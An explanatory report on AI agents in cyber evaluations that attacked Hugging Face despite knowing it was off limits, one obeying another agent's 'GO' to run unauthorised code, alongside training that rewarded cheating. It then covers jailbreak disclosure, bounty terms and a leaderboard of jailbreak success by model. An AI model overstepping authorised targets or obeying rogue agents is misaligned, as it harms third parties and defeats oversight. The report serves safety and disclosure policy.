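An AI evaluation needs somebody to set and enforce limits, as exercise control does in a war game. The first limit is a list of the systems the agent may attack. ExploitGym's instructions were fairly strict, since they allowed each agent to use only one flaw. AISI's were looser, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

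Written limits are not enough, because OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway. The network has to block access to anything that is not on the list of permitted systems. This makes the test less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet, but a limit set from the start distorts the results less than the limits the controllers imposed midway through the Millennium Challenge exercise.

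Testers may also be able to keep some protections without hiding what a model can do. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If those instructions don't also lower the scores, testers could keep them and switch off only the filters that block hacking.

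Someone also needs the authority to stop the test and the willingness to use it. At Millennium Challenge, exercise control stepped in because the red team was winning. At OpenAI, staff let a suspicious run continue on 27 June, and the company restarted its evaluations on 7 July before the leaders of the security response understood what the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as missed warnings.

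Agents must also be able to tell who is giving them orders. During the attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and ran the code.

A stop signal is useful only if someone is monitoring the test. OpenAI already had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI refined its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so a different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert, but the misbehaviour had begun three days earlier. General network monitoring caught it, since nobody was watching the evaluation itself as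 it ran.

Armed forces warn ships and aircraft to keep away before a live-fire exercise. Testers cannot warn the whole internet, but they can tell victims quickly. Anthropic told the three organisations three days after finding the incidents. Hugging Face did not learn who was responsible until a week after the attack ended. In the meantime, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it reported the attack to law enforcement and tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected.

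### What the testers changed

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July, moved to block the test altogether the next day, and later locked away the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, for the latest models it planned to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI now requires its monitoring software to run during any reinforcement learning or evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Pausing is therefore the default, whereas on 27 June a run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Half an hour should be soon enough to limit an attack like this one, which took hours to spread. OpenAI is also training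 its models to report a broken task instead of cheating, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

AISI is auditing its past evaluations and will require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding live monitoring that can block forbidden actions, along with tests to confirm that an agent can solve each task in the intended way. Impossible tasks only partly explain why AISI's agents misbehaved, because some did so even when they had the instructions they needed.

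Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although the faulty environment belonged to a partner. On 31 August it was still analysing its own incidents and AISI's.

These are the organisations' own descriptions of their reforms. METR did not assess OpenAI's, because the agreed terms of its investigation excluded them.

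### What the reports disclosed and withheld

OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long and METR's is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI described the attack in detail, and Hugging Face had already published a timeline so thorough that Willison called it a "crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches". Both companies were broadly following coordinated disclosure. Hugging Face had closed the openings in its own systems, and OpenAI had reported the flaws in the other software to its maker and helped test the patches.

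OpenAI was more protective of its model. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let METR publish only 30. OpenAI also removed some figures and some information about how it had trained and used the model. It cited intellectual property, not safety, as the reason. It did disclose that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, and that such behaviour became more common as training went on. But other developers would need to know more about the training to avoid producing a similar model, and that information would help them more than details of patched flaws.

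The patches do not stop hostile groups from copying the idea of having hundreds of agents organise an attack among themselves, as OpenAI expects them to do. OpenAI could not have kept the idea secret, because Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that a swarm of AI agents had attacked it.

The best evidence for publishing comes from Anthropic, which started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found a breach that had gone unreported since April. AISI also said it was publishing so that others could learn from its experience. It seems unlikely that the Hugging Face incident was a publicity stunt to show off powerful models, although Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face had gone to the authorities before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI's report is embarrassing to OpenAI.

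A better criticism is that OpenAI had too much control over the outside investigation. It set the dates that METR could examine, which excluded the first warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. It could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had argued for tracing such behaviour back to its causes in training, but this investigation did not cover those causes. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the American board that investigates air crashes, guaranteed by law if necessary.

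OpenAI gave METR free use of its models but no other compensation, and METR stands by its conclusions. But METR acknowledged that, while negotiating the edits, it had considered that companies might stop inviting investigators. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have this concern.

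## Reporting a jailbreak or publishing it: Mindgard and Moonshot, 2026

METR could study the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had invited it to. Most people who find a jailbreak have no invitation, so they first have to find someone at the company who will read their report. If nobody answers, they have to decide whether to publish the jailbreak. In the summer of 2026, Mindgard, a British firm that tests the security of AI systems, faced that decision over Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

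### An email and no reply

In July Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm models to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September. Mindgard said it heard from Moonshot only after the BBC asked the company for comment, according to bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard. It had also begun an internal review.

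Mindgard waited 47 days before publishing, about as long as CERT/CC's embargo and about half as long as Project Zero's. By the standards of software security, Mindgard was reasonably patient with Moonshot, which it says had ignored it.

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, defended publication by saying that the firm had told Moonshot first and was withholding essential details of the method, according to *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian account of the BBC report. Readers learned that the jailbreak existed and roughly what it had produced, but not how to repeat it.

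This also made the claim hard to check. Garraghan said that a jailbroken Kimi would volunteer ideas about other dangerous subjects and become "inventive and creative", which suggests a universal jailbreak. But Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that Mindgard had not established whether any of the advice would work, so the finding is about Kimi's safeguards and doesn't show whether its advice would help an attacker. Mindgard also sells security testing and may win customers from this kind of publicity.

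Moonshot replied that its own tests had found a "high refusal rate" for such requests. That could be true without contradicting Mindgard. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports November tests of a later Moonshot model, which gave harmful help 0.3% of the time when asked directly and up to 99.4% of the time when the testers used a bypass. A refusal rate based only on direct requests doesn't show how a model responds to people who try to get past its safeguards.

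### Copies that nobody can repair

Kimi is an open-weight model. Moonshot can add filters to its own service and train the next version to resist the jailbreak, but it can't change the copies people already downloaded.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and was due to publish its weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mindgard sent its first email on 27 July. If Moonshot kept to its schedule, even an immediate reply would probably have come too late to affect the first downloads.

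The usual argument for an embargo does not apply to those copies, because waiting longer would not have brought a patch. The public can, however, stop relying on the built-in refusals. For example, a business that runs Kimi as a customer-service assistant has a reason to add its own filter once it knows that the safeguards fail. Such filters do not prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who wants the model's help with a biological weapon will not install one.

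A published jailbreak may also be less useful to an attacker who has the weights. As Gopal and colleagues' hackathon showed, someone who knows how to retrain the model can remove its safeguards cheaply, without a clever prompt. A jailbreak is more useful to people who lack that skill, or who use Moonshot's own website, where Moonshot can still stop them.

Mindgard also believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computing infrastructure behind the model and connect to the internet, turning the service into a base for attacks. If so, this problem is much closer to an ordinary software flaw than the jailbreak itself. Moonshot controls its own servers and could restrict what the model does there, so an embargo on the details of this finding would have been worthwhile, even though one on the jailbreak did little to protect downloaded copies.

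None of this makes open weights a mistake. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. But open weights shift some of the work of stopping misuse to the police. Garraghan and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that governments should put more effort into identifying and prosecuting people who misuse AI. Governments will find that harder with a downloaded model, because its developer has no record of what people ask it.

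### Where a researcher can take a jailbreak

Moonshot's silence was not unusual. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reviewed the channels that American developers offered in August for reporting jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit that supports AI safety research, and has found universal jailbreaks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

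In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. FAR.AI has personal contacts at most of the large developers and its reports get more attention, but Gleave says the developers dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act.

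The table sets out the channels that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

| Developer | Channel for jailbreaks, August 2026 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bug bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Researchers apply, and sign a confidentiality agreement covering everything they submit |
| Anthropic | Bug bounty for the same weapons | Researchers apply, and may not discuss even repaired jailbreaks without permission |
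| Anthropic | Open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No payment and no confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may tell other developers |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside its products | Google does not promise to act |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | Its bounty programme excludes problems with the model itself |
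| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | The programme covers conventional security flaws |

Anthropic opened its cyber programme after the government forced Fable 5 offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why that programme is so much freer than the one for weapons. They may be right, but there is also a better reason for the two to differ somewhat. Fixing a model doesn't take back weapon instructions that somebody has already extracted with a jailbreak, whereas the owner of a program can repair a flaw that a cyber jailbreak helped to find.

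Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that a company might prefer not to answer because a documented warning could help victims prove negligence if the jailbreak later contributes to a disaster. In 2024, legal scholars had already raised this concern about records of AI risks. It would be hard to show that fear of lawsuits explains any particular silence, since a company with an overloaded inbox might also fail to reply. Either way, a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether anyone is working on a fix.

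### Google's case against a disclosure programme

Google considers a disclosure programme the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It therefore leaves them out and relies on the reporting buttons in its products.

The premise has some merit, because a model that learns to refuse one jailbreak prompt may still accept a slightly different one. A programme that paid for each variation could spend a lot of money without making the model much safer.

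Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on only a few examples. If so, the first report of each class is very valuable. They also tried Google's buttons. One lets a user mark a reply as unsafe, but it doesn't acknowledge the report or let the user track it. The legal form asks why the content was unlawful in the user's country. Neither has a place to explain a method that works on hundreds of different requests, and an engineer would need that explanation.

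Even if Google is right about how long a repair takes, that supports a longer embargo but doesn't explain why the company wouldn't want to receive the report. A developer could also limit the cost by paying only for universal jailbreaks, or for the first example of a new class, and accepting other reports without payment.

### The price of a bounty

The two bounty programmes for weapons get reports to engineers, but they restrict what participants may disclose. OpenAI's terms state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent.

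Some secrecy is justified. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could be dangerous if it appeared on social media before the developer had fixed it, and the model's replies could remain dangerous long after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object that the agreements never expire and cover even the fact that somebody found a jailbreak.

Coordinated disclosure relies on the threat of publication to get flaws fixed, and a permanent agreement removes that threat. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Results from CAISI's contest suggest that such shared weaknesses are common.

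Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and later criticised the order against Fable 5, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it, perhaps without being paid. Some people evidently won't sign. When OpenAI advertised a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on Hacker News objected to the terms, and one with relevant interests said the agreement was a lot to ask. Online comments are poor evidence of how many skilled researchers stay away. Those who do stay away have few good options, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks simply post them on X.

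Anthropic has argued that people who find jailbreaks may be tempted to sell them to criminals if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting them. Its open cyber programme pays nothing and its paid programme requires confidentiality, so neither offers both payment and the right to publish later, as a conventional bug bounty with an embargo would.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful replies secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a deadline had passed. They could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Developers now grade each report themselves, often by rules the researcher can't see. Under the proposal, they would publish their grading standards, and an independent expert would ideally hear appeals. A developer would need its leadership's approval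 to overrule that expert, and would include such decisions in published statistics.

### Safe harbour

Researchers who test a model for dangerous answers usually break its terms of use. The company could close their accounts or, in principle, sue them. A safe harbour is the company's promise not to do either if they act in good faith and follow stated rules.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, called for such promises and for developers to open broad disclosure programmes, modelled on bug bounties, with legal protection built in. The 34 authors included Rumman Chowdhury, who helped to organise the 2023 DEF CON exercise, and Nicholas Carlini, who later led the writing of Anthropic's technical post on Mythos Preview. Longpre and Appel's summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), also asked for a common reporting standard and a system to coordinate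 the reports.

Many software companies already offer a safe harbour, but it often applies only to flaws that their disclosure programmes cover. A company that excludes jailbreaks from its programme may therefore leave the people who report them unprotected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this uncertainty discourages some researchers from reporting.

A company's promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company, and in many countries possessing certain material, such as sexual images of children, is a crime whatever the motive. The company also has to distinguish researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers after they are caught. Clear rules help with this, and could protect people who report promptly, save no more harmful output than they need as proof, and never pass it on. An attacker who had kept a jailbreak for months would have trouble meeting those conditions.

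Safe harbour probably matters less for an open-weight model like Kimi. Open weights make a jailbreak harder to fix but easier to study, because a researcher can test a downloaded copy without an account that Moonshot could close. The model's licence may still set conditions.

### One report for many developers

Even if every company had a perfect reporting channel, someone who found a flaw could still have many forms to fill in. On 1 July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes how anyone can enter a flaw once and the tool sends the report to everyone who needs it.

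One of the recipients is CERT/CC, which has handled software flaws since the Morris worm. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review a report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build products on their models. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalogue that security teams already use. This could be useful for open-weight models, because a firm that runs its own copy of Kimi has no relationship with Moonshot but may well check the catalogue.

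When FLARE-AI launched, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. It existed when Mindgard wrote to Moonshot, but there is little reason to think it would have produced a faster answer. CERT/CC can contact a developer repeatedly and set a publication date, but it can't make a company in Beijing reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and create an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would check finders' identities, accept reports all year, and grade every report by the same rules. Outside specialists would judge whether the harmful answers are accurate. The clearing house would then notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under an embargo. When the embargo ended, the finder would receive credit and a payment from a fund supported by developers. The clearing house would also publish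 how many jailbreaks each model had and how long each developer took to fix them.

These figures would be the most valuable part for outsiders, who currently can't compare how quickly OpenAI and Google repair jailbreaks because they don't know when the reports arrived. A dated receipt would also weaken the legal motive for ignoring a report, since the warning would be on record whether or not the company answered.

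But the proposal creates risks. A collection of working universal jailbreaks would attract thieves much more than the separate files researchers keep now. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, as OpenAI found when it shared GPT-2. If five developers receive a jailbreak and one takes three months to fix it, the other four must either stay quiet about a problem they have solved or expose the fifth. A clearing house that depends on developers for funding may also hesitate to embarrass them.

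The clearing house could reduce the first two risks by sending each developer only what it needs to reproduce the attack on its own model, and by deleting the full prompts once they all have a fix. The delay caused by the slowest developer is harder to avoid. The software industry has had the same problem with flaws that affect many manufacturers, and has usually dealt with it by setting a common date and publishing then.

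The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks. It covers several of the most important developers without requiring a new institution. But the public can't see how often members use it, and it doesn't help an outsider who can't get any member to look at a report.

### Do attackers reuse published jailbreaks?

The strongest reason for this caution is the fear that attackers could copy a published jailbreak. Long embargoes and strict agreements may be justified if attackers copy what researchers publish, but they protect much less if attackers mostly invent their own methods. The evidence shows that people can reuse public jailbreaks and that criminals do reuse one another's. There is much less evidence on whether criminals reuse researchers' work.

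FAR.AI's July 2026 test is the best evidence that reuse is possible. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 elements of known jailbreaks, most of them from published research, public code and online communities. The elements can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose 500 more.

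They tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tested each combination on eight requests per area and dropped those that failed on more than half, then repeated this with 24. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in an area counted as a universal jailbreak.

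| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Someone choosing combinations at random would need about 16 attempts on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 (1,000 ÷ 63) and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,000 combinations tested was a universal jailbreak for the other two models, so their rate is probably below 0.3%, which means more than 300 attempts on average if the collection contains one. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

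An automated system scored the replies, and people checked 600 of them. The system counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the table more likely understates the number of jailbreaks than overstates it. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Like Mindgard, they measured safeguards, not uplift.

They mostly adapted the public material instead of copying it, because they expected developers to have blocked well-known prompts word for word. The idea behind a prompt was still useful when its wording no longer worked. If that is typical, describing a jailbreak's method but withholding its exact text, as *ADVERSA* did, protects less than it appears to against skilled readers. It still hinders unskilled readers, who can paste a prompt but can't rebuild it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's suggestion that researchers describe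 their work "at a high level" would therefore need to be interpreted strictly, especially while any affected model hasn't been fixed.

The same results also support publication. All four developers could read the same public sources, and two of them had built safeguards that stopped every combination. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Public knowledge of jailbreaks seems to have been dangerous mainly where a developer had not acted on it. Between versions 4.3 and 4.5, Grok improved in only one of five areas. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on the older version and none on the newer one.

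Despite GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI had left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. These methods take more resources but work better against strong safeguards.

The two models that failed came from developers that exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, while the two that resisted came from developers that pay for reports. Four companies are too few to show that bounties make models safer, and there may be another explanation: a company that spends heavily on safeguards may be more willing to pay people to test them.

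FAR.AI also had to decide what to publish. It removed operational details, sent the developers a full version before release, and offers it on request to governments, other developers and established researchers. But it named the weakest models, gave a price for each, and published within about a month of its first tests. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out, an attacker refused by one model will probably try another. A ranking saves that attacker some time, which makes it an attention hazard. It also helps customers and governments choose a safer model and puts pressure on the two developers that did badly. Customers probably learn more from the ranking than attackers do, because an attacker can find out which models refuse by trying a few, while customers rarely test safeguards.

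A red team did all this work. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a study of attackers by Open Measures, a company that monitors online threats. Open Measures researcher Ryan Aliapoulios says jailbreaking used to be a niche hobby but now has a division of labour across several platforms. People discover methods on an anonymous message board, improve them together in chat groups, and sell the results through a messaging app. Aliapoulios also thinks that X leads newcomers to these groups, though he calls this a subjective impression.

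Infosecurity Magazine reports that in 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal posted a jailbreak tutorial on a forum and was selling a hacking tool based on it within three months. He was reusing his own work, so a stricter policy at universities or security companies would not have stopped him.

Such cases show that a written explanation can quickly become a product, and a researcher's explanation might serve as well as a criminal's. They also fit Bullwinkel and colleagues' observation that handmade jailbreaks circulate widely on forums. But forum users and researchers take material from each other. Timm and colleagues took some of theirs from the same kinds of community and pooled it with published research, so we can't tell from their counts how much of the danger came from either source.

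AI developers that keep records of blocked requests could settle much of this by doing for jailbreaks what Bilge and Dumitras did for software flaws. They could take the publication date of each research paper and check how often its method appeared in the months before and after. A sharp rise after publication would be good evidence for longer embargoes. If the method was already common, attackers probably learned little from the paper. Developers would have to search for adapted versions as well as exact copies, and they would miss everything that people did with downloaded models such as Kimi.
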